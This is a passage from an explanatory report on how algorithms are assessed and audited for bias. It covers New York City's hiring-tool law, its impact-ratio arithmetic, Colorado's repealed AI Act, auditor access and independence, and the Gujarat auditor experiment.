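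This was one completed form, and Canada has since added questions that require explanations. But the criticism doesn't depend on anyone being evasive.

Open questions can also get vague answers. China requires companies to register certain algorithms with the government and to write short answers about their design and risks. Matt Sheehan and Sharon Du of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, examined a partly public filing on the "hot search" list of the social network Weibo. According to Mehta and colleagues, Sheehan and Du found it so general that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed its contents. The unpublished part may be more informative.

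Mehta and colleagues suggest that such vagueness is not always deliberate. Companies may not know how one component of a system contributes to something as broad as social unrest, so they use metaphors and simplified language. This is a reason to ask developers first about decisions they made. The makers of the ranking tool know where they got their training data and what they did with missing reviews. If a regulator asks about the tool's effect on social mobility, even honest developers may be able to answer only in general terms.

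The Canadian register has similar gaps. Das and colleagues found that its entries describe what each system can do and how it makes work more efficient. They include much less about how free staff are to disagree with the system, what training staff receive and how uncertain the system's outputs are. The researchers studied only the descriptions, not the systems, so they can't show that any department hid something. Some of the gaps may exist because the register doesn't ask for the information. Interpreting the entries also took judgement, and the researchers did not calculate how often separate coders would agree.

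Europe's data protection impact assessments are harder to study because organisations don't have to publish them. Outsiders can't easily take a representative sample, and the assessments that organisations choose to publish are probably among their better ones.

Language models may make written answers harder to judge. A long, fluent assessment used to show at least that somebody had spent time on it, but a company can now give a language model a product brochure and get ten polished pages in a minute. Regulators would have to look for details they can check, such as the number of training records or the share of those records that describe women. The use of a model wouldn't by itself show that an answer is empty, since a model could also help developers write a clearer account of what they did.

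### New York's reliance on agencies' own reports

Information is easiest to leave out of a report when reporting is voluntary. In 2023, an audit by New York State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli's office found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to governing AI in New York City. The audit covered January 2019 to November 2022 and looked at a sample of agencies, including the police and the child welfare service. The comptroller recommended that the city's Office of Technology and Innovation adopt a unified framework for AI, identify gaps in its policies, and fill those gaps.

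Smart Cities Dive reports that a follow-up audit, dated 27 August 2026, found that the office had only "partially implemented" all three. As of April, the city had not finished its process for assessing the risks of AI tools, its requirements for approving them, or its procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias.

The comptroller's office repeatedly raised concerns about the city's dependence on what agencies choose to disclose, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). Agencies underwent risk assessments on a "consultative or voluntary basis". The city also relied on them to report which AI tools they used, and it still had no complete inventory. An agency could therefore avoid questions about a tool by not reporting it.

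The city replied that its annual report in March had listed a record number of algorithmic tools. Without an independent inventory, nobody can tell whether this is because agencies are reporting more fully or because they are using more AI. The city council has also passed laws creating an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to examine agencies' tools and take complaints from the public. The office was due by June 2026, and as of the follow-up audit the city had set aside money for six positions but announced little else.

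New York State has a similar problem. According to *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026), only 13 of the state's roughly 100 agencies publicly reported using AI in a way that could "directly impact the public". The low number raised concerns that the state's guidelines are too ambiguous. An agency that uses software to sort applications before an official reads them could avoid the assessment, without giving a false answer, by arguing that the official, not the software, affects the public.

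### Colorado repeals its requirement

Colorado tried to make assessments compulsory for private companies. Its AI Act, signed in May 2024, required companies that used "high-risk" AI systems to run a risk management programme and carry out an impact assessment every year. They also had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and report certain matters to the state's attorney general. An employer in Denver would have had to assess the ranking tool annually.

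The act never took effect. The legislature spent two years and three sessions trying to amend it, according to the Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), and postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged it in federal court, and President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. The attorney general, Philip Weiser, then confirmed that he would not enforce the act that summer while its replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

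On 9 May 2026, the Colorado House voted 57 to 6 to replace the Colorado AI Act, according to PPC Land's *Colorado passes SB 26-189, the AI decision law that rewrites the rules* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the new law five days later. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). It drops the impact assessments, the risk management programmes and the duty of reasonable care. Companies must instead tell people when automated tools materially influence important decisions about them, and explain unfavourable decisions. Existing state anti-discrimination law applies to the tools, as DLA Piper (2026) notes.

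Supporters of replacing Colorado's 2024 AI act thought it regulated AI too heavily. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links their concerns to the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and to the European Union's decision to delay parts of its own AI Act. A bipartisan committee of Colorado legislators recommended the new approach. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto's *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (2026) counts the annual assessments and risk management programmes among the old act's most burdensome requirements.

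Critics objected that the legislature had removed the parts of the act meant to prevent harm. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the US privacy advocacy group EPIC, lists the impact assessments among the "important safety and testing requirements" that Colorado gave up, along with the duty of care and the reports to the attorney general. People still have the right to correct inaccurate information about themselves and, in some cases, to have a human reconsider a decision, but these rights apply only after an adverse decision, when a tool has already put them at a disadvantage.

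Neither side could point to results, because no company had to complete an assessment under the act. Lawyers at Holland & Knight, a firm that advises businesses, made the complaint about burden, and they may well be right about the work involved. But an annual assessment could also have become evidence of whether a company had taken reasonable care to prevent discrimination, so companies would have had the same reason Selbst describes for writing cautiously.

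The repeal weakens Selbst's long-term hopes more than it weakens the case for open questions. Selbst expected technology companies to resist disclosure through lobbying and public opposition, but also thought norms would improve over the years as regulators learned from the record and companies copied the leaders. Colorado repealed the requirement before there was any record to learn from. From January, a Denver applicant with a career break can get an explanation after the ranking tool contributes to a rejection, but the state will not have required the employer to check beforehand whether the tool treats career breaks as a sign of poor work.

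## How does an audit check a system against a standard?

An auditor depends less on a company's candour than the reader of an impact assessment does. If the Denver employer's assessment left out career breaks, its readers would have no information about how the tool handles them, but an auditor with the right data could compare how the tool ranks people with and without career breaks. The auditor needs a precise requirement to test the tool against and enough access to run the test.

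### Three activities called auditing

The three uses of "audit" that Selbst lists involve quite different work. An auditor using a list of best practices would ask the maker of the ranking tool whether it recorded where its training data came from and put a named person in charge of addressing bias. The maker could answer yes to every question and still sell a tool that ranks women lower, because the list covers the company's conduct and not the tool's rankings.

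Someone who tests inputs against outputs, like the journalist with paired CVs, learns how the tool behaves regardless of the quality of the company's paperwork. Journalists often do this without the company's cooperation. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues prefer not to call such testing an audit in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), because they reserve the word for work by examiners with formal access to the system.

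A regulator that supervises a company checks it repeatedly, asks follow-up questions and can order changes. It can therefore catch a problem that appears only after an update, but it needs permanent expert staff. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, note that data protection authorities may have the legal power to audit algorithms but lack the resources, and usually investigate in other ways.

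### The criterion audit, step by step

Lam and colleagues propose a "criterion audit", in which an independent outsider determines whether a system meets the requirements of a law or another standard. It combines a checklist with a test, since some items on the list concern the results of a bias calculation. All of them work for BABL AI, a company that sells such audits, and they acknowledge that it would benefit if audits became common. An audit of the ranking tool under New York City's hiring law would go like this:

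1. Fix the scope. The auditor uses a questionnaire or interviews to learn what the tool does, who uses it and whether anyone has tested it for bias.
2. Write the criteria. The auditor turns the law into conditions that evidence can confirm or refute. These are public and the same for every company, so the auditor can reuse them.
3. Gather evidence. The company submits documents for each criterion, such as a description of its data and its own bias calculation. The auditor asks for more where they fall short.
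4. Test the evidence. The auditor checks that the documents are true, for example by reading communication logs or watching staff repeat the calculation.
5. Form an opinion. The auditor decides whether the evidence satisfies each criterion. The tool complies only if it satisfies all of them.
6. Report. The auditor publishes the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion, then certifies whether the tool passed.

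Lam and colleagues derive 14 criteria from the New York law. Eight concern the bias calculation, which is all the law explicitly requires. Three concern who in the company is accountable for bias, and three concern the company's own risk assessment. Lam and colleagues include these six because a company that hasn't thought about how its tool could discriminate may calculate the wrong thing.

In their example, which fits the ranking tool well, a company's risk assessment notes that recruiters mostly contact the candidates on the first page of results. The auditor should then check whether the bias calculation takes the first page into account. A company that counted everyone on the list as "selected" would report equal rates for men and women even if the first page were nearly all men.

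In this version of the audit, the company does the calculation and the auditor verifies it. Lam and colleagues also describe a direct assessment, in which the auditor tests the system. Direct testing is a better safeguard against rubber-stamping, but they prefer verification because it costs less when a company has its own audit team, and because auditors who run the tests themselves may not judge their own work impartially. The second reason seems weaker. An auditor who repeats the calculation from the raw data can find errors that they might miss if they only watched the company's staff repeat it.

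The division of labour comes from financial auditing, where a company prepares its accounts and an auditor gives an opinion on them. Lam and colleagues also borrow its requirement for sufficient and appropriate evidence, its search for material misstatements (errors large enough to matter to a reader), and its practice of stating how much assurance an opinion offers.

AI auditing has no established equivalent yet for other parts of financial auditing. Financial auditors choose among four types of opinion, each with a fixed meaning. One is a disclaimer, in which the auditor declines to give an opinion and must explain why. AI auditors have no widely adopted set of outcomes and little agreed training in how to judge borderline cases, so two firms could both pass the ranking tool and mean different things by it.

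### What New York City requires of hiring tools

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has completed a bias audit of the tool within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use without a valid audit counts as a separate violation.

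The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) took effect on 5 July 2023, according to the department's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. The rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gave equal weight to the tool's rankings and a recruiter's reading of the CVs would apparently not need an audit.

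The auditor must compare outcomes by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by each combination of the two, and report how many people the calculation leaves out because their sex or race is unknown. The law does not cover disability, pregnancy or age, a gap that Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues link to industry lobbying in *Auditing the Audits*. The ranking tool could therefore have a complete bias audit every year without anyone checking how it treats career breaks.

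### The arithmetic for tools that select people

If a tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates the impact ratio from selection rates. Gerchick and colleagues use an example with 100 men and 100 women, of whom 50 men and 40 women advance:

| Group | Applicants | Advance | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 50 | 50 / 100 = 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 |
| Women | 100 | 40 | 40 / 100 = 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 |

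The women's ratio of 0.8 just satisfies the four-fifths rule. If one fewer woman advanced, the ratio would be 0.78 and would fail the rule. The city requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum for it.

A result that depends on one person could easily be chance, so US employment practice also looks at statistical significance. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, use a standard test that divides the gap between two selection rates by the typical size of a chance gap:

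z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the combined selection rate. They count a gap as adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96. With 50 men and 39 women advancing, z is about 1.6, so the gap does not count. The ranking tool selected 120 of 400 men and 60 of 300 women, which gives a ratio of 0.67 and a z of about 3.0, so its gap counts as adverse impact.

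The rule requires auditors to use enough data for a "statistically significant" audit but doesn't define the phrase. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the meaning of a test depends on what the auditor presumes, much as a court case depends on who has the burden of proof. The figures for 50 men and 39 women are consistent with both no real gap and a gap of 20 percentage points. They would therefore not give an auditor enough evidence to reject either a presumption that the tool is fair or a presumption that it is biased.

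Small groups make this problem worse. In one of the rule's examples, the impact ratio for women as a whole is 0.979. The tool selected 7 of the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, which gives them a ratio of 0.789. One more selection would have raised it to about 0.90. The rule lets an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does, but the auditor must justify the omission and still publish the group's size and selection rate.

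### The separate measure for tools that score people

Some tools give each candidate a score and let the employer choose the cutoff. For these, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the median. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group. In the rule's example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, so the women's impact ratio is 0.82.

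The ranking tool gives scores and the employer picks whom to interview, so an auditor would probably use this measure. Half of the 700 applicants score above the median. Suppose they are 200 of the 400 men and 150 of the 300 women. Both scoring rates are 50%, so the impact ratio is 1. But the employer interviews only the top 180 applicants, 120 men and 60 women, and the impact ratio for interviews is still 0.67.

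Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) criticise the measure for this reason in *Local Law 144*. They argue that both this measure and the one in an earlier draft of the rule, which compared groups' average scores, miss differences elsewhere in the distribution. In one of their theoretical examples, two groups have the same average and median score, 50, but one group's scores are more spread out. If the standard deviations are 6 and 14, the city's measure gives a ratio of 1. But an employer that interviewed only people who scored above 60 would interview about 5% of the group with the narrower spread and 24% of the other, a ratio of about 0.2.

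They also studied a recruitment company that had trained ten models to score candidates from 0 to 100 and used 50 as its cut-off. They checked each model's scores by gender and by ethnicity, which made 20 comparisons. The city's median measure and the company's real cut-off led to different conclusions in four of them. In three of those four, the ratio was below 0.8 at the real cut-off but not under the median measure. The median measure was therefore usually right for this company, whose cut-off was in the middle of the scale. It would probably be less accurate for an employer that interviews only the top few per cent.

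Filippi and colleagues suggest averaging the ratio over every possible cut-off, or reporting the share of cut-offs at which it is at least 0.8. Both measures would catch the problem in the theoretical example, but they also count cut-offs that no employer would use, unless the auditor gives likely cut-offs more weight. If an employer has a fixed cut-off, it would be simpler to calculate the ratio at that cut-off.

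### How access limits what an auditor can find

All these calculations require data, and the company usually decides how much of it the auditor sees. For the ranking tool, different kinds of access would support different findings:

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's outputs for CVs the auditor chooses | Whether adding a career break lowers a candidate's rank | Why it does, and how many real applicants it affects |
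| The employer's records of applicants and results | Impact ratios for real applicants, by job and by year | Which design choice caused a gap |
| Code, training data and design documents | That the developers gave missing reviews the lowest score, and any reasons they recorded | How the finished tool treats people, unless the auditor also runs it |

Cen and Alur argue that auditors should at least have black-box access, which means they can submit inputs of their choice and see the outputs but not the workings. The same training data can produce models that behave differently, so an auditor can learn how a model will treat applicants only by testing the finished version. Cen and Alur compare this access to crash-testing a car. Black-box access also protects trade secrets and lets an auditor run the same test on many tools.

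Outputs can't show what the developers intended or whether they worked carefully. Cen and Alur cite Facebook, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes when it ranked posts. The change amplified emotional content, and the company didn't detect the problem until 2019. An auditor who had read the ranking objective might have made the company justify the weighting earlier.

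In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need more than black-box access. White-box access to a model's inner workings lets auditors test it with stronger attacks and interpret it better. "Outside-the-box" access to code, documentation, data and internal test results lets them examine how the company developed the model and design more targeted tests. Cen and Alur also accept that black-box access is sometimes too little, but they doubt that auditors who have to check many systems can study each one in full.

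An auditor with access to internal records can find patterns that totals hide. Bommasani and colleagues obtained about 4 million job applications from pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. Across all applications, the company's models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. US guidelines apply to each job separately, so the researchers repeated the calculation for each position and, after correcting for the number of tests, found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data. New York's rule allows an auditor to pool several employers' records, so a seller in the same situation could publish the more reassuring overall ratio of 0.90.

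Even five years of internal records may not reveal the cause of a gap. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona's public employment agency, whose staff use a commercial platform, TalentClue, to search for candidates and draw up shortlists. Men and women did equally well overall, but for jobs with mid-range salaries the women's impact ratio was 0.786. The audit team could not see how TalentClue matches people to jobs, and the agency had no record of whom the searches left out or why its staff chose some candidates over others. The team therefore had little way to tell how much of the gap came from the software and how much from the staff.

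Poor data can also produce a wrong finding. Zaccour and colleagues trained a model to predict reoffending from the records of about 25,800 people on parole in the US state of Georgia, then simulated audits with less data. The model was about 7 percentage points more likely to label Black people than white people as future reoffenders. When the simulated auditor had only 1,000 records, over 10% of samples suggested bias against white people instead. With 500 records, 25% did. Leaving out one important variable when querying the model could also mislead the auditor.

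The simulated auditor did better with simple totals. Zaccour and colleagues gave it only a table for each group with the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, with random noise added to protect privacy. The results were generally reliable if the tables covered more than 5,000 people. In 2021, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only tables like these to examine the tax authority's system for detecting childcare benefit fraud, and its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings. An auditor who wants one overall comparison may therefore be better off with totals for everyone than with detailed records of a few hundred people. But the pymetrics totals would not have revealed the problem with particular jobs.

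Readers can't judge an audit without knowing what the auditor saw, so Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose their access and methods. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks querying a system and see limited internal information. At the highest, they verify the company's conduct continuously and look for active deception. A bias audit of the ranking tool could also state its level of assurance, so applicants would know whether the auditor examined the records or only read the company's summary of them.

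### What a checklist does well

Fixed criteria make results comparable. Gerchick and colleagues could combine 116 New York bias audits into one dataset because the law prescribes the same rates and ratios for every employer, although finding the audits and converting their different formats took hundreds of hours.

An auditor can also repeat the same measurement every year. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Galdón-Clavell could see the change because the measure stayed the same. If the agency had instead described its efforts in its own words each year, a reader could not have told whether the gap had changed or only the wording.

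The calculation is quick to verify, although checking the numbers that go into it takes longer. A company also finds it harder to obscure a number than a written answer. The lawyer who made the developers' candid answer vague wrote nothing false, but could not have made an impact ratio of 0.67 vague without lying. The company can still argue about what counts as being selected, or which applicants belong in the data, so Lam and colleagues' criteria require it to define its dataset, groups and favourable outcome. The auditor can then challenge each definition.

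## Does it matter whether the auditor is inside or outside the company?

Company staff and hired consultants who dispute how the maker of the ranking tool defines "selected" may annoy the people who pay their salaries or decide whether to hire them again. A journalist doesn't have this worry, but may never learn which definition the company used.

| | First-party: the company's own staff | Second-party: outsiders under contract | Third-party: outsiders independent of the company |
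|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Code, data, documents and colleagues | Whatever the contract allows | Often only the tool's outputs, unless the law gives them more |
| Independence | The company can overrule or dismiss them | The company chooses them, pays them and may rehire them | They have no job or contract to lose, though the company may sue |
| Timing | Any stage, including before release | Whenever the company commissions the work | Usually after release |
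| Publicity | The company decides | Depends on the contract | The auditors decide |

An insider could find the rule about missing reviews in the training code, ask the developers why they wrote it, and get it changed before the tool ranks anyone. But if managers launch the tool anyway, people outside the company may never hear about the problem. A journalist who submits paired CVs can report publicly that the tool marks down applicants with career breaks. By then some applicants have already missed out on an interview because of the tool, and the journalist still doesn't know the cause.

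Insiders who try to publish criticism risk losing their jobs. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) recounts that Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models. Outsiders face legal threats. New York University researchers who studied how Facebook delivers advertisements received a cease-and-desist order, and Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, subpoenaed civil society watchdogs.

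Auditors hired by a company can get inside access, but only on the company's terms. HireVue, which sells job interview software, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit one of its assessments. ORCAA reviewed documents about the assessment but did not independently test its data or models. Anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Pymetrics, the company whose application data Bommasani and colleagues later analysed, helped frame the questions in its own audit. Raji, Xu and colleagues conclude that an outside audit may work no differently from an internal one if the company chooses the auditor, the scope and the access, and little happens afterwards.

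### The internal audit framework of 2020

Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, set out the best-known procedure for internal auditors in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). They wanted companies to find harms before release, and they describe the work as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". Auditors check a system against the company's own declared principles, such as fairness or privacy, because the industry had no agreed standard.

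They call the framework SMACTR, after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. An internal audit of the ranking tool would go like this:

1. Scoping. The product team hands over its project proposal and a statement of the principles it intends to follow. The auditors write an ethical review of the planned use and a social impact assessment, which identifies possible harms and how severe they would be. They barely touch the tool at this stage.
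2. Mapping. The auditors record who built each part, read the documents about earlier versions, and interview the engineers. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering for listing the ways a design could fail. One entry might be that the tool ranks people with career breaks too low.
3. Artifact collection. The auditors use a checklist to confirm that the team has produced every document they need. These can include a datasheet, which describes the training data, and a model card, which describes how the model performs for different groups. If a document is missing, the auditors may make the team write it or write it themselves.
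4. Testing. The auditors try inputs that could trigger the failures on their list, such as two CVs that differ only in a career break. They combine the likelihood of each failure with its severity and rate the risk high, mid or low.
5. Reflection. The auditors compare the results with the company's principles and agree on repairs with the engineers. They then collect all the documents in a design history file, an idea from the medical device industry, and summarise it in a report.

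The company can then release the tool, change it or abandon it. Raji and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary clients. One wants photo booths that take a picture when people smile, and its project goes ahead after the engineers add more varied faces to the training data. The other wants software to screen for child abuse, where a missed case could lead to a child's death and a false alarm could separate a family. That project might stall or end.

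Only the testing stage looks much like the audits in New York. The rest resembles an impact assessment, and one of the documents is in fact an impact assessment. The work starts before release, and the auditors interview developers about how they built the system. Raji and colleagues advise against yes-or-no checklist questions and suggest asking designers to describe how they assess ethical risks. The design history file should let a reader reconstruct the key decisions later. If it contained an interview in which a developer explained the rule about missing reviews, someone investigating career breaks two years later would have the lead that Selbst wants documentation to provide.

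But Selbst also wants people outside the project to have access to the documents. Internal auditors report mainly to their own colleagues, and the company can keep all the records private. Raji and colleagues expect outside auditors to use such records, but their framework gives outsiders no right to see them.

Without those records, an outsider can't complete the early stages. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) describes an outside audit of the social network X that used the available part of its code. Even partial access to code is unusual, since most outside audits of online platforms infer how an algorithm works from its outputs. The researchers could not question engineers or see undisclosed settings, so they listed the points where they could investigate no further, in place of the records that mapping and artifact collection would have produced.

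The 2020 framework is a proposal illustrated with invented examples, so it can't show how often internal auditors would stop a harmful product. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that these auditors share their employer's interests and that their audits could become "acts of reputation management".

### Who pays the auditor: an experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on independence comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, the state has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) calls these auditors third parties, but they were second parties in the three-party scheme of Moss and colleagues.

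As safeguards, the regulator certified auditors, barred them from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and could revoke their certification for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, and the measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed about half of them in a new system for two years and left the others in the old one. The new system changed four things:

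- Assignment: the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- Payment: auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900, from a central fund. This was enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Back-checks: staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
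- Accuracy bonus: in the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants in the old system, which let the researchers compare the two systems. In the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, meaning soot and dust. Most of their readings fell just under the limit. The back-checks found that 59% of the plants exceeded the limit.

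Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings in the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully where they had an assigned plant and a fixed fee. So the difference can't simply be due to more honest firms joining the new system.

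About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. The regulator usually reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, which fits this pattern.

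The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on honesty. A few plants in the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the most extreme values shrinks the overall effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the economists' research centre, reports a 28% cut in "air and water pollutants". That wording makes the result for air sound firmer than it was.

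The experiment also can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A central fund does little if plants can still pick a lenient auditor, and an assigned auditor whom nobody checks can take a bribe.

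Gujarat extended random assignment of auditors to the whole state in 2015. Polluting plants still pay for their audits, but software now assigns the auditor and the price is fixed, according to J-PAL. The plants can no longer look for an auditor who will give them a better report.

### From chimneys to hiring tools

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries, although they believe the conflict of interest exists in every market where companies hire their own auditors. New York City could copy the basic arrangement fairly easily by certifying a pool of auditors, assigning one to each employer at random and charging a set fee.

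Back-checks would be simpler here in one respect, because pollution varies from day to day, while a second auditor with the same applicant records should get exactly the same impact ratio. But if the employer had deleted some rejected women from the records, both auditors would calculate the same wrong ratio. The engineering colleges avoided this problem by taking their own samples at the plants. To do the equivalent, a second auditor would have to extract the records directly from the employer's systems or run the ranking tool on other CVs, and both require access.

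An accurate report also needs to have consequences. Gujarat had legal limits and a regulator that shut off electricity, so a plant far above the limit had good reason to worry about accurate readings. New York has no minimum impact ratio. An assigned auditor might report 0.67 where a hired one would have found a way to report 0.85, and the employer could publish the lower figure and keep using the tool. Changing who pays might therefore make audits more accurate without making the tools fairer.

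Some companies would escape the audit. In each year of the experiment, about three in ten plants filed no audit, even though the regulator could close them for it. The new system made no clear difference to that share. Plants that didn't file usually claimed that the rules didn't cover them, and an employer whose recruiters also read the CVs could make the same claim.

Auditors also need more time to understand an algorithm than a chimney. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they must first learn a client's business, as in finance. Random assignment also needs enough auditors who can do the same job to the same standard. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, with required qualifications and standard methods of measurement. AI auditors have no common qualifications or methods.

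The effect probably runs in the same direction for algorithmic audits, because a consultant who hopes for repeat business has the same reason to be lenient whether the client makes dye or software, but there is no basis for expecting the same 80%.

### What other audit systems do

Evidence from other fields supports this. *Outsider Oversight*, by Raji, Xu and colleagues, compares American audit systems, including those for company accounts, nursing homes, organic food and children's toys. It cites research showing that car owners who can choose an emissions tester pick a lenient one, and that testing stations with more services to sell are more likely to pass cars that should fail. A study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient at places they had inspected before.

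The evidence for rotating auditors as a remedy is mixed. A new auditor looks at the company afresh but knows less about it. With the ranking tool, an auditor who had spent a year learning how the employer stores its records might be the most likely to notice that some are missing.

All the audit systems in the comparison give auditors some way to see confidential information. Raji, Xu and colleagues therefore reject trade secrecy as a reason to keep AI auditors out, and consider lack of access the most serious weakness of AI auditing. Companies can give auditors access without handing over their code. For example, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tests face recognition products by having companies run their models through a special interface that protects the models.

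The access problem is hardest at the companies that build the most capable AI models. To reach the highest level of assurance described in *Frontier AI Auditing*, auditors would need the access of an insider while staying independent of the company. The usual first-, second- and third-party arrangements don't provide both.

Independent auditors can also be wrong. NIST regularly tested face recognition for years before it measured whether errors differed between demographic groups, which it did only after *Gender Shades* was published. In one study, food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspectors more accurate and consistent.

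Raji, Xu and colleagues make several recommendations for AI:

- A regulator or accreditation body should choose the auditor, or a central fund should pay.
- An oversight board should set rules for auditors and discipline those who break them, as the US board for company auditors has done since the Enron accounting scandal.
- Auditors should register every report, with at least a summary available to the public or to approved readers.
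- A national system should collect complaints about algorithms, so that auditors know where to look.

Complaints would be a biased guide, because residents of poorer and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems such as damaged streets, and rejected job applicants may not know that software ranked them. Raji, Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that their survey is selective, and that one reform may achieve little without another. For example, full access to the ranking tool is less useful if the auditor hopes to sell the tool's maker a consulting contract.

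### Which audits lead to change

An accurate audit can still be useless if nobody acts on it. Birhane and colleagues looked at what happened after audits by academics, journalists, campaign groups, law firms, consultancies and government bodies. Journalists' investigations had the most effect. They led, for example, to the end of a liver transplant allocation algorithm that favoured rich patients in cities, and to a settlement that required Facebook to stop using one of its audience tools for housing advertisements.

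Law firms' work differed depending on their clients. Foxglove, a non-profit that represents people harmed by technology, helped end the use of an algorithm that graded British school-leavers' exams and another that sorted visa applications. Luminos.Law, which works for companies, markets much of its work as "privileged and confidential", so outsiders can't tell what that work changed.

The effects of consultancies' audits were also mostly unclear, and Birhane and colleagues describe those audits as "subordinate to client needs". HireVue did stop using facial analysis after ORCAA's audit, but only once the campaign group EPIC had complained to the Federal Trade Commission.

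Even so, Birhane and colleagues conclude that an audit's goal, target, scope and publicity can affect its impact much more than its timing or the type of auditor. An audit that names one product and demands one change is harder to ignore than a general warning about bias. Academics are often outsiders too, but their audits rarely came with demands, and many had no obvious effect. Insiders may find a fault early but fail to persuade anyone senior to fix it.

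This is compatible with the Gujarat experiment, because Duflo and colleagues measured whether auditors told the truth, while Birhane and colleagues looked at whether anything changed afterwards. A company's own auditor might write an accurate report that managers ignore, and a newspaper might force a company to act on a cruder test.

The comparison between professions is limited, however, because the researchers chose two of the most prominent outlets, ProPublica and The Markup, to represent journalism, and these are likely to have more influence than most. An internal auditor who quietly persuades a company to drop a bad product leaves no public trace. The findings therefore show that journalists' successes are the most visible, but they don't establish that insiders achieve less.

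### The case for hiring an assessor

Some practitioners think that contracted work is the best option for now. In *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments*, Hasan, Brown and colleagues define an audit as work for the public in which an independent auditor reaches a verdict under established rules, and an assessment as work for a client that ends in advice. They argue that second-party assessments are currently the main way to examine an algorithm's effects on society, because auditors have few settled rules to apply.

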